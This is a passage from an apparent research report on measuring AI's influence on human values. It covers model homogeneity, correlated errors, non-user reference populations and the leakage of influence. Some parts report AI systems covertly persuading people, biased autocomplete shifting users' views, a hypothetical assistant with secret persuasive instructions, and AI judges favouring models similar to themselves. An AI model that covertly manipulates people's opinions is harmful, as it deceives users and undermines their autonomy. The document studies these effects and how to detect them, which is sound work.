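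In every country, people's preferences were spread widely over both scales. In English, all 21 models leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and their range covered only 41% of people's scores. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models moved towards traditional and security values in Hindi. Noise probably explains part of the difference in spread between people and models, because each person's score on a scale is based on roughly seven choices, while a model's is based on every request. But noise would not put all 21 models on the same side of the centre, where people's scores cluster.

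Models from different countries are also alike. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) turned Reddit posts seeking advice into 15,000 multiple-choice questions whose options each expressed a different basic value, such as security or tradition. They counted how often each of ten models, five American and five Chinese, chose each value. Any two models' counts had a correlation of at least 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. Among 47 Americans, the correlation between pairs ranged from −0.79 to 0.98, though some of that spread is due to chance because each person answered only about 110 questions. The models' average also correlated with the people's average at 0.99. A test that compared only averages would therefore rate these models as excellent and miss that they lack people's variety.

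The best-known study of similarity is less conclusive. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and reported on 25 in detail. They scored how close two answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum, and answers from different models had average scores of 0.71 to 0.82. Two models produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

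*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the models' answers and found that scores of this size are weaker evidence of repetition than they seem, because two answers that express different ideas already score about 0.7 if they respond to the same request. The paper still found some repetition, as pairs of answers from the same model exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas did.

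The original study also lacked a human comparison. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, about 80% of the answers compared it to a river. But people have made that comparison since antiquity, and nobody knows how many would make it today. The researchers tried to collect human answers online, but suspected that AI had written most of them and left them out. A reference population could supply this baseline.

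It is unclear whether models are becoming more alike. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) found that answers from different companies' models had become more similar over three years, but the average distance between them fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on ordinary users' requests. *The One-Word Census* (2026), which covers 105 models, found that newer ones tend to give more conventional one-word answers. That trend weakened and was no longer statistically significant when small and large models were analyzed separately.

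### How many independent checks several models provide

The most important question when using several models as a check is whether they make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models on questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. Choosing the best model from each developer may therefore add less variety than it appears to.

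A standard formula shows how much shared error costs. If n models are equally reliable and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent models. The formula compares how much the average of n correlated errors varies with how much the average of unrelated errors would. At ρ = 0 all n models count in full, and at ρ = 1 they count as one. As n grows, the result approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

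| Average correlation of errors | 3 models | 5 models | 9 models | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

With a correlation of 0.6, adding a sixth model raises the total by only 0.03. Adding an equally reliable source whose errors are unrelated to the models' would raise it by 1, if the answers are weighted well. This is a strong argument for including even one group of holdouts alongside many models.

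*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar models could not raise that above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. In each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the two models came from different companies. Kohli estimated that panels of ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges on the same kinds of task.

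*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models used to grade other models give higher marks to those that make mistakes similar to their own, even after accounting for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%).

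These correlations can't be applied directly to values, because calculating them requires a right answer against which to count errors. For values, researchers could instead count a model's departures from what people would think without AI. They would then need holdouts, or a record from before AI, to find out how independent the models are of one another.

### Why models converge

Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so the models pick up many of the same assumptions. The later stages of training narrow the range of answers further. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared 13 models and found that the same training method narrowed answers by different amounts depending on the data. Models may also change in similar ways when their developers buy data from the same suppliers. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) suggests this as one reason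 the writing style of GPT, Claude and Gemini became more direct at about the same time.

Developers also train models on one another's output. Microsoft, for example, trained Orca on answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) analyses networks of models that are each repeatedly retrained on their own human data and on other models' output. It finds that this exchange shrinks the differences between models, by an amount that depends on how much output they share and which models are trained on which. Experiments with simple artificial data and small images agreed with the analysis but did not include language models.

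A two-model version of their training rule shows the effect. Suppose one developer's human data give an average answer of 40 to a moral question and another's give 70. If each model learns equally from its own human data and from the other model, the models settle at 50 and 60. The gap has shrunk from 30 points to 10, though both developers kept all their human data.

Using several separate models could weaken the feedback loop. In the earlier lock-in example, 100 people and one AI who gave each other's beliefs a weight of 0.2 had a threshold quantity of 4, above the limit of 1. If the same people were divided equally among five AIs that learned only from their own users, the quantity in each group would be 0.8, and none of the groups would lock in. The benefit disappears if each AI gives each of its 20 users five times as much weight. It also shrinks if the AIs learn from one another, because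 that reconnects the loops.

### Making models more varied

Training on more varied preferences is the remedy with the most evidence behind it. In preference optimisation, people can only choose views that appear in the models' answers. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time on average. When they asked the model to write four answers representing diverse values, this rose to 60%, and the share of sets with an answer that favoured security rose from 30% to 53%. Models trained on choices between these varied answers learned people's differing preferences much better than models trained on choices between ordinary answers from 21 models.

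Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries. It should help developers build models that serve people with different values. The dataset does less to make models independent, since a model still wrote the answers and several developers may train on the same data. People in a reference population could help by writing some of the answers, which would also add views that no model offers.

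Communities could also build their own models, but most would have to adapt an existing one because of cost, and few have enough writing of their own to train a capable model from scratch. Kim and colleagues found that models with the same underlying architecture share more errors, so an adapted model would be less independent. Models trained only on historical text avoid many of the common influences, but they lack information about recent events.

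If a public body ran a model, different people would decide what the model should value, and its data and training could be open to inspection. But public ownership alone would not make the model's errors different from those of commercial models. Anyone who funds a public or community model as an outside check should therefore compare its errors with those of other models before relying on it.

### What a comparison of models can catch

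Comparing models works best for detecting a slant that one developer has introduced, by accident or on purpose. Suppose five models rate how much grown children owe their parents at 59, 60, 60, 61 and 75 on a 100-point scale. The 75 stands out, and someone can investigate it. The same method could expose an assistant with secret instructions to argue against basic income, or a new version that suddenly gives different moral advice. But somebody has to make the comparison regularly, because a person who uses a single chatbot sees only its answers.

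But if people who had never used AI would give an average answer of 45, all five models are too high, and comparing them cannot reveal this. The comparison also cannot reveal effects of using AI at all, such as asking friends for advice less often.

Researchers could also randomly assign people to different models and track their values. If one group moved 12 points and the other 10, the two-point difference would show that the choice of model matters. As in the basic-income experiment, researchers would need a group that used no AI to find out how much of the 10-point shift common to both groups came from AI.

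## Who abstains from AI, and how to correct for it

Many people have never used a chatbot. They far outnumber the Amish, and researchers can survey them without a bishop's consent. But nobody assigned them to abstain, and some abstain because of the values researchers want to measure.

### What non-users say about themselves

In February 2026 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 adults. *Why don’t people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 51% never used chatbots, ranging from 34% of those under 30 to 77% of those 65 and over. Pew had recruited its panel at random. The sampling error for the full sample was 1.6 percentage points, according to *Pew finds privacy and accuracy concerns keep many adults off AI chatbots* (2026), a local news report on Pew's October analysis of the same survey.

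Pew asked the non-users about five possible reasons. Lack of interest was a major reason for 60%, concern about personal information for 54%, distrust of the answers for 45% and not knowing how to use a chatbot for 29%. Pew did not ask about moral objection, so the survey cannot show how many people refuse on principle. Two-thirds of non-users thought they were unlikely to start within a year. The 40% of non-users who said "not at all likely" make up about a fifth of all American adults.

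The reasons people give for not using AI depend heavily on how the survey asks. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* reports that 64% of non-users in the European Union saw no need for generative AI in 2025 and only 7% cited privacy or security. Spain's statistics office, INE, found that a similar 67% saw no need, but 44% were worried about privacy or security. The Spanish answers add up to more than 200%, so people could give several reasons. The EU figures add up to 94%, which suggests most people gave only one. Someone who has no need for a chatbot and also distrusts the company behind it may therefore look indifferent in one survey and worried in another.

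### People who refuse and people who never got round to it

Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides*, surveyed 1,906 Italian-speaking adults, of whom 373 had not used a chatbot in the past year. Of these non-users, 40.5% had not heard of chatbots or did not know how to use them, and 59.5% had chosen not to use them. Seven in ten of those who lacked knowledge or skill said that help with understanding and using chatbots might change their minds. Among the deliberate non-users, 32% had no interest in ever using one. The deliberate non-users also include people who saw no use for a chatbot, so not all of them abstained on principle.

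Many Americans who don't use chatbots would like to. *Attention to Non-Adopters* (Zhou, Gligorić and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 23 people who rarely or never used them. Many were struggling to learn the technology rather than resisting it, and one was waiting for a lesson that a younger sister had promised. In a separate survey of 230 people, non-adopters were more than four times as likely as regular users to list physical tasks among their three most important tasks, and 60% more likely to list caring for others. These answers may reflect people's circumstances more than their values, but they are a reason not to assume that non-adopters who have no objection to AI are otherwise just like its users.

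People who refuse AI on principle are easier to find in particular professions. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025) collected 210 written explanations from scientists who did not regularly program with AI. Forty-five gave ethical reasons, most often environmental harm or the conduct of AI companies, and 45 wanted to build or keep their own skills. About 40 said they did not need the tools, about 40 that the tools saved no time, and about 40 that the tools made mistakes. Some scientists gave more than one reason, and some may have used AI for work other than programming.

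Taylor, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*, interviewed 15 queer artists in the United States. Eight never used generative AI, and seven of those eight disliked it. The artists saw their art as a way to build community, and they opposed the exploitation of workers. They refused AI partly as collective resistance. For these artists, abstaining expresses their values, though 15 volunteers can't show how common such views are.

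People who dislike AI do not always abstain from it, however. Young adults are the Americans most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves, yet they use chatbots the most (McClain, 2026, *How Americans' opinions and use of AI differ by age*).

How badly selection distorts a comparison depends on both the group of non-users and the question being asked. A retired farmer who has never tried a chatbot and a biologist who objects to AI's energy use both count as non-users. The farmer's values may be ordinary for someone of that age and place. The biologist's probably differ from other people's on the environment and large companies, but perhaps not on what grown children owe their parents.

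### Why weighting by age is not enough

Self-selection bias arises because people who choose to abstain from AI already differ from those who don't. Pollsters usually deal with unrepresentative samples by weighting. If a sample has too many old people, they count each old person's answer for less and each young person's for more. This works only if the people in the sample would answer the question as others their age would.

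Suppose that half of the young and half of the old prize self-reliance. Among the young, 40% of those who prize it abstain from AI, as do 20% of the rest. Among the old, the figures are 80% and 60%. If the two age groups are equally large, 60% of all abstainers prize self-reliance, ten points more than in the whole population. Weighting the abstainers by age raises this to 62%, because it gives more weight to young abstainers, 67% of whom prize self-reliance, compared with 57% of old abstainers. Weighting by education or region would not help either, unless they happened to be correlated with prizing self-reliance.

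The Italian survey shows how little weighting can do. It recruited volunteers online, and 80.4% of them used chatbots. Weighting by gender, age and region changed this only to 80.1%. Eurostat found that most people in the EU had not used generative AI that year, so the true Italian figure is probably much lower. Savoldi and colleagues acknowledge that people who avoid AI may also avoid online surveys about it.

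Researchers will find it even harder to recruit abstainers through websites that pay people for small online tasks. Zhou and colleagues found that only 5% of American workers on such sites had never used a chatbot, while 66% of the public had never used ChatGPT. The few who abstain despite working online are probably unusual in other ways.

### A small correlation in a shrinking group

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for errors of this kind. Meng was writing about surveys that miss part of the population, but the formula also fits a reference population. Imagine the answer that each person would give to some question if AI had never influenced them. Researchers can observe this answer only for abstainers, so they use the abstainers' average as an estimate of everyone's. The error in that estimate is

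error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ,

where f is the share of the population that abstains, ρ is the correlation between abstaining and the answer, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers. The formula is pure algebra. The error equals the covariance between abstaining and the answer, divided by f, and that covariance is ρ × σ × √(f × (1 − f)).

The table below shows the errors for a correlation of 0.05. The last column gives the size of a random sample that would be about as accurate if it were drawn from the whole population and somehow kept free of AI influence.

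| Share abstaining | Error in standard deviations | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.05 | 400 people |
| 20% | 0.10 | 100 people |
| 10% | 0.15 | 44 people |
| 5% | 0.22 | 21 people |
| 1% | 0.50 | 4 people |

Surveying more abstainers does not reduce these errors, because f is the share of people who abstain and not the share who answer the survey.

If half the population abstains and a yes-or-no question splits everyone evenly, a correlation of 0.05 means that 52.5% of abstainers would say yes, against 47.5% of users. This difference is small, but the resulting error of 0.05 standard deviations is already larger than the 0.034 by which the covert chatbot campaign moved opinion on basic income. When only 1% abstain, the error also exceeds the open conversation's effect of 0.36.

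The table makes the strong assumption that the correlation stays the same as AI spreads. With 1% abstaining and an evenly split question, a correlation of 0.05 would mean that 75% of abstainers say yes. Meng shows that the correlation could not exceed about 0.1 under these conditions, and it would be that high only if every abstainer said yes.

How well abstainers represent everyone else depends on who takes up AI first. Suppose that 2% of the population refuse on principle and differ from the average by half a standard deviation, while all other abstainers are average. When half the population abstains, refusers make up one in 25 abstainers and the error is 0.02 standard deviations. The error rises to 0.25 when 4% abstain, and to 0.5 when only the refusers are left. The Italian answers suggest that people who lack skills are more open to starting than those who have chosen to abstain. If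 principled refusers abstain longest, abstainers will become a worse guide to everyone else as AI spreads. The same sorting can happen inside an established community, as when young people leave the Amish.

Researchers cannot calculate the correlation from the abstainers alone, because no official count will ever show what AI users would have thought without AI. Meng could calculate it for a survey about the 2016 American presidential election because officials later counted the votes. Trump voters had been slightly less likely to report their choice, a correlation of about −0.005. This made answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, no more accurate than those from a random sample of about 400.

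### Values measured before AI

The closest thing to a direct check on whether abstainers already had different values is a panel survey that recorded its members' values before late 2022. Researchers could see which members later abstained from AI and calculate how strongly abstaining correlates with their earlier answers. A correlation near zero would suggest that abstainers were not unusual to begin with, at least on questions similar to those in the earlier survey.

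They could also weight abstainers so that their earlier answers match those of the whole panel. In the self-reliance example, weighting by age and 2021 answers lowers the estimate from 62% to the correct 50%, if those answers were perfectly accurate and nobody has changed their mind since. But survey answers are noisy. If one in five of the 2021 answers was wrong, the same weighting gives 58%, which removes only a third of the error. Asking several questions about each value would help, because mistakes partly cancel out.

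This method needs answers from 2021, which do not exist for people who were children then or for newer questions. It also needs abstainers who held each view in 2021. If everyone who held a certain view then now uses AI, weighting the remaining abstainers cannot make up for their absence. Even if abstainers and users started with the same values, those values might have diverged over the following years without AI.

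Browsing histories can also be useful records. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) used American households' browsing from before ChatGPT to predict how strongly each household would be drawn to it, then compared households by this prediction rather than by whether they adopted it. The paper found that adopting ChatGPT increased leisure browsing and left the time spent on productive tasks unchanged. The method works only if earlier browsing affects later behaviour solely through the adoption of AI. This assumption would be hard to believe in a study of values, since people who visit different websites probably also meet different ideas there.

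### Comparing reluctant and indifferent abstainers

Researchers can look for selection effects by grouping abstainers by their reasons. If people who refuse AI on principle and people who have no use for it give the same average answer to a question, principled refusal is probably not distorting the results for that question. If the refusers average 70 on a 100-point scale and the indifferent average 52, the combined average depends on the share of refusers, and the indifferent are probably the better guide.

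People who want to use AI but don't know how may be an even better reference group, because their values did not lead them to abstain. They tend to be older and less educated, which weighting can partly correct for. But they are likely to start using AI soon, so this group may be the first to disappear.

Even if indifferent and principled abstainers agree, neither group is necessarily representative, since both might be less ambitious at work than users, for example. The comparison also needs better questions than those in existing surveys, because people who answer "not interested" may have a moral objection. Interviewers could ask separately whether people object to AI, whether they would find it useful and whether they could use it if they wanted to. They should ask early, before people who later adopt AI have a reason to remember their objections differently.

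### Ranges instead of single figures

When researchers cannot remove the bias, they can report a range wide enough to allow for it. Suppose that 51% of people abstain from AI and 60% of them say yes to a question. Without AI, the AI users might all have said no or all have said yes, so the share for the whole population lies between 31% and 80%. This range requires no assumptions about users, but it is too wide to be very useful. If only 1% abstained, it would run from 0.6% to 99.6%.

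A modest assumption narrows the range of possible effects. Suppose that 75% of users now say yes, and that without AI their figure would have been within 10 points of the abstainers' 60%. If so, AI has raised the users' figure by between 5 and 25 points, which establishes the direction of the change but not its exact size. Researchers can also report how wrong the assumption would have to be to overturn this finding. Here, users would have to be 15 points above abstainers for reasons unrelated to AI.

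The 10-point figure should be based on evidence. Meng suggests using errors measured in similar surveys to judge the likely size of errors that researchers can't measure. For values, the natural choice is the largest gap between future users and future abstainers on comparable questions in 2021. Researchers should set the figure before they see the new results, so that they can't choose one that gives the answer they prefer.

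### Paying people to stop

Random assignment solves the problem directly, because a coin toss is unrelated to anyone's values. Economists tried it first with social media, when Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Those who did spent more time with friends and family, knew less about the news and became less politically polarised.

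In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the method to AI between May and July 2026. They randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day, and paid them at a rate of $40 a week. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. In the two-week group, 81% of those who finished the study complied fully.

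Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations compared with the one-day group, and the difference was 0.16 two weeks after the study ended. Participants also met more people face to face, and some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help that they would otherwise have sought from AI. Emotional state did not change significantly. The effect on loneliness was greater among people who had been using ChatGPT for longer, but not among those who used it for more hours a day.

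Zhao and colleagues did not measure values, but their experiment shows that researchers can persuade several hundred ordinary users to stop using AI and can check most of what they do. Selection can still return through recruitment and dropout. Of the 7,900 people screened, 2,895 were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Only 1,250 met all the criteria, and half of those took part. The results therefore describe people who would accept that payment, and those who depend most on AI may have refused. Dropout was also uneven, with 86% of the two-week group completing the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group, who could earn much less. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for this difference and got similar results.

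A study of values would have to last longer than two weeks, because two weeks without AI, like a phone-free week at a citizens' assembly, would undo little of AI's earlier influence. A short experiment might find no effect even if years of use had greatly changed people's values.

### Helping people to start

Experiments that introduce AI to new users avoid this difficulty, because researchers can record people's values before any direct use. But few have included a comparison group that goes without AI. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people for four weeks and randomly varied how they talked to an assistant like ChatGPT and what they talked about, but no group went without a chatbot. These assignments made no overall difference to psychological and social outcomes. People who chose to use the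 assistant more fared worse, but this may reflect self-selection, since unhappy people may turn to chatbots more often.

A better design would recruit non-users who want to learn to use AI, then teach a random half of them now and the other half a year later. Researchers can correct for people who don't keep to the plan. Suppose 60% of those taught now become regular users, 20% of those waiting start on their own, and the two groups' average answers differ by 2 points. The lessons changed AI use for 40% of people, so the average effect on those people is 2 / 0.4, or 5 points, provided the lessons affected values only through AI use.

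That estimate would not apply to people who refuse AI on principle, because they would never sign up. It would also become harder to obtain each year because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, the number of non-users is shrinking. In Pew's survey, 21% of non-users, or about one American adult in nine, thought they were at least somewhat likely to start using a chatbot within a year.

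## How AI influence reaches people who do not use AI

A person who never uses a chatbot may still read AI-written text in a newspaper or hear a neighbour repeat a chatbot's arguments. Researchers who use such people as a reference population need to know how much AI influence reaches them and by what routes.

### AI that comes with other software

The most direct route is AI that people use without having chosen it. Search engines such as Google now place an AI-written summary above their results. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 60% of American adults said they read these summaries, 30% said they did not and 10% were unsure, while 49% used chatbots. Even if every chatbot user read the summaries, at least 11% of adults read them without using chatbots, which is more than a fifth of non-users. Among those aged 65 and over, 38% read the summaries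 and 23% use chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries*.

Accurate AI summaries can influence readers too. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in which AI-written accounts of history slightly shifted people's opinions, even when the facts were right and the questions neutral. Email programs and word processors also offer to finish people's sentences, and PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that biased suggestions can affect the writer's views. Someone could accept such suggestions every day and still truthfully answer in a survey that they never use a chatbot.

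### Text that AI wrote

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 24% of web pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The share has risen by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025. It was 33% for English-only pages and 17% for pages with no English.

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower figure, 10% of English-language pages in July 2026, based on the pages that one detector flagged. Visokay and colleagues used the same detector and a second one, corrected for the AI text that detectors miss and the human text they wrongly flag, and left out very short pages. The gap between 10% and 33% suggests that the estimate depends heavily on such choices. Bestvater and colleagues also found signs of AI in more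 than a third of pages published after ChatGPT's release. That figure is rough because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, according to Pew Research Center's account of its method.

The web pages people read probably contain less AI text than the web as a whole. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 27.5% of pages from the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses, but on 11.6% of pages from the few hundred sites at the centre of the web.

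In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran an AI-text detector on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. It classified 9.1% as partly or wholly AI-written. The share was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. People in a secluded village who rely on a local paper may therefore read more AI-written news than city residents who read a national one. Readers would seldom know, since only 7 of the 200 flagged articles that the researchers checked by hand disclosed AI use.

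Doctors and teachers can pass on what they read in research papers to people who do not use AI. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an estimate that scientists used a language model on at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024.

Books, sermons and private letters are harder to sample than web pages, and there seem to be no comparable figures for them. They may matter more to a religious community than the web does. Listeners trust their preacher, who doesn't have to tell them if a chatbot helped prepare the sermon. The Amish minister's wife who noticed that a chatbot had written her Valentine's note knew her husband's style well, but a congregation would be less likely to notice the same thing in a visiting preacher's sermon.

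### Chatbot words in human speech

Conversation is a less direct route, because the AI's influence has to pass through another person. Researchers have studied this route mainly through vocabulary. Chatbots overuse words such as "delve", "boast" and "meticulous", which makes their influence on vocabulary fairly easy to trace.

In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) searched podcasts for words that ChatGPT uses more often than people do, and they later extended the study to April 2026. They analysed 824,634 episodes that a program had classified as unscripted, so speakers were unlikely to be reading AI-written text aloud. To identify the words, they had GPT models edit human writing and noted which words became more common. For each word they then built a synthetic control, a blend of other words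 whose use had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release. The blend predicts how often people would have said the word without ChatGPT.

Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology podcast episodes than predicted. The excess was about 31% in business and education podcasts and 9% in a sample covering all topics. In sports podcasts, the word was 7% less common than predicted. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common (13 of them clearly) and 8 became less common (2 of them clearly).

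The rise in "delve" did not last. By the end of the study, its use in science and technology podcasts was 15% below the prediction. Speakers may have begun to avoid the word because it had become well known as a sign of AI writing. Newer versions of ChatGPT also used it less. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed more common than predicted.

ChatGPT might have picked up words that were already coming into fashion. To test this, Yakura and colleagues repeated their analysis with 28 earlier start dates and found no rise at any of them. They were less able to rule out that ChatGPT had also changed the use of the words in the synthetic controls, although they chose control words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids.

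A smaller study, *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025), found more mixed results. It compared 22 million words of conversation from 17 podcasts before and after 2022. Of 20 words associated with AI, 14 became more common and 6 became less common, but only 5 of the increases were statistically significant. The words' synonyms showed no overall change. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the shift or the language was changing anyway.

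Yakura and colleagues found that a chatbot can change people's vocabulary without their noticing. They had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two names for each object, such as "mug" or "cup". After a three-minute distraction, the participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 people noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

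The evidence from Yakura and colleagues does not fully support their conclusion that human language can no longer serve as an independent anchor for AI training. The people in their experiment talked to a chatbot, and many of the podcast speakers probably did too. The weak rise across all topics could mean that the change had not spread far beyond regular users. Nobody seems to have recorded the speech of people who avoid AI to find out whether it has changed.

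### From one person to the next

In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024) tested the first step in passing on AI's influence, which is whether people carry a chatbot's words into later conversation with another person. They had 97 people answer customer complaints with help from a version of ChatGPT instructed to be either warm or formal. In face-to-face interviews afterwards, each remark contained an average of 3.00 words that the participant's own chatbot had used, compared with 2.79 words used by a chatbot of the other kind. The difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance. They did not test whether the interviewers picked up the words in turn.

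*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) tested a longer chain. Participants played a game in which people almost never discovered the best strategy, accepting early losses, on their own. In 15 groups, the first of five generations included three AI players that had learned the strategy. Members of each later generation watched a player from the one before. In 9 of the 15 groups, people were still using the strategy in the last generation, whose members had never seen an AI play. This is good evidence that people can pass on something they learned from AI to others who had no contact with it. But the strategy earned more points, and 87% of participants chose to watch the highest scorer available. Moral views have no score, so they may spread more slowly or for different reasons.

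No study seems to have followed an opinion from AI users to people who do not use AI, but Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) modelled something close to it mathematically in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*. They first asked nine language models to improve people's social media posts while preserving their meaning. The models still shifted the opinions in the posts, for instance in favour of feminism and against atheism. In the mathematical model, members of a network form their opinions partly from posts that an AI has edited.

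A simplified version of that model shows how such editing can hide AI's influence when researchers compare users with non-users. Everyone starts at 50 on a 100-point scale. Each person's opinion then becomes a weighted average of that starting point (20%) and the posts they read (80%). Half of the people have an AI edit their posts, which moves each post a tenth of the way towards 100. Everyone ends up at about 58, including those who never use the AI, because they all read the same posts. Researchers who compared the two halves would find no difference, although AI had moved both by about eight points.

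Holdouts may also mistake repetition for independent agreement. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026) analyses social media posts that carry an AI credibility rating. Users see the rating and the judgements of earlier users, which the same rating has influenced. Similarly, if a holdout asks five neighbours about a rumour and all five have asked the same chatbot, their answers are not independent.

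### Laws, prices and lessons

The least direct influence comes through institutions. A legislator's staff may use AI to draft a bill, a shop may use it to set prices, and a teacher may use it to write worksheets. There is little evidence on how much these uses affect values. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on about 6% of pages at government and university addresses (.gov and .edu), compared with 29.5% at .com addresses.

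AI can influence people through prices, even if they never read AI-generated text. If AI makes factory furniture much cheaper, an Amish workshop may have to close, and its former owner may come to think differently about work and self-reliance. Insulating a community from AI cannot prevent this unless the community also stops trading with outsiders. The law also applies to people whether or not they use AI.

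### How leakage hides an effect

Standard methods for comparing two groups assume that treating one person does not affect another, which is reasonable for most drugs. When this assumption fails, statisticians call it interference. The leakage of AI influence to people who do not use AI is a form of interference, and it usually makes AI's effect look smaller than it is.

Let ℓ be the fraction of AI's influence on users that also reaches holdouts. If AI moves users by 10 points, it moves holdouts by 10ℓ points, and researchers see only the difference between the two:

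observed difference = (1 − ℓ) × true effect.

The number of people needed to detect a difference is inversely proportional to the square of that difference, so the required number grows by a factor of 1/(1 − ℓ)². The last column of the table applies this to the effect of 0.36 standard deviations that Velez and colleagues measured for one openly persuasive conversation.

| Leakage | A true 10-point shift is measured as | Sample needed grows by | People needed in each group |
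|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 points | 1 | 120 |
| 20% | 8 points | 1.6 | 190 |
| 50% | 5 points | 4 | 480 |
| 80% | 2 points | 25 | 3,000 |
| 90% | 1 point | 100 | 12,000 |

A larger sample makes the observed difference more precise but leaves it too small. Researchers who know ℓ, the share of AI influence that leaks to non-users, can correct the difference by dividing it by 1 − ℓ. If they observe a difference of 5 points and half of the influence leaks, the true effect is 10. If they know only that leakage is between 30% and 70%, the true effect could be anywhere from about 7 to 17. The correction also magnifies other errors. If self-selection accounts for 2 of the 5 observed points, dividing by one half turns that into an error of 4.

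Leakage can also be negative. Holdouts who dislike what they hear from AI users may move away from it, as some podcasters may have done by using "delve" less. Comparing holdouts with AI users would then exaggerate AI's effect on users.

### Measuring leakage

Researchers could ask holdouts to keep an exposure diary for a week every few months, noting what they read, whom they talked to and any AI they knowingly used. Researchers, rather than the holdouts, should judge which sources contain AI text, because people often cannot tell. In Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*, 13% of adults were unsure how often they came across the summaries. At the rates Russell and colleagues found, a diary listing 20 articles from small local newspapers would include about two that AI had at least partly written.

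Researchers could check for AI influence without relying on people's memories by recording ordinary conversation each year and counting the words that chatbots favour, along with synonyms that they don't. They would need to track many words across a lot of speech, because any one word may be rare. In the podcasts that Anderson and colleagues studied, "delve" came up about four times per million words after 2022, or roughly once in 26 hours of speech. Asking people to choose between two names for the same thing, as Yakura and colleagues did, would be much quicker.

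The word lists would need regular updating as models change and people learn to avoid the best-known signs. English lists would also miss much of what is said among the Amish, many of whom speak Pennsylvania Dutch at home, and among Yiddish-speaking Hasidim. Someone who does not use AI can still adopt an opinion that came from a chatbot if a neighbour expresses it in plain words, so an unchanged vocabulary does not prove that values are unaffected.

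Once researchers can measure exposure, they can compare several groups instead of only users and holdouts. If groups with exposures of 80, 50 and 20 on a 100-point scale give average answers of 58, 55 and 52, a straight line through those points predicts an answer of 50 at zero exposure, even though nobody in the study is at zero. The podcast results follow a rough gradient of this kind, from science and technology down to sports.

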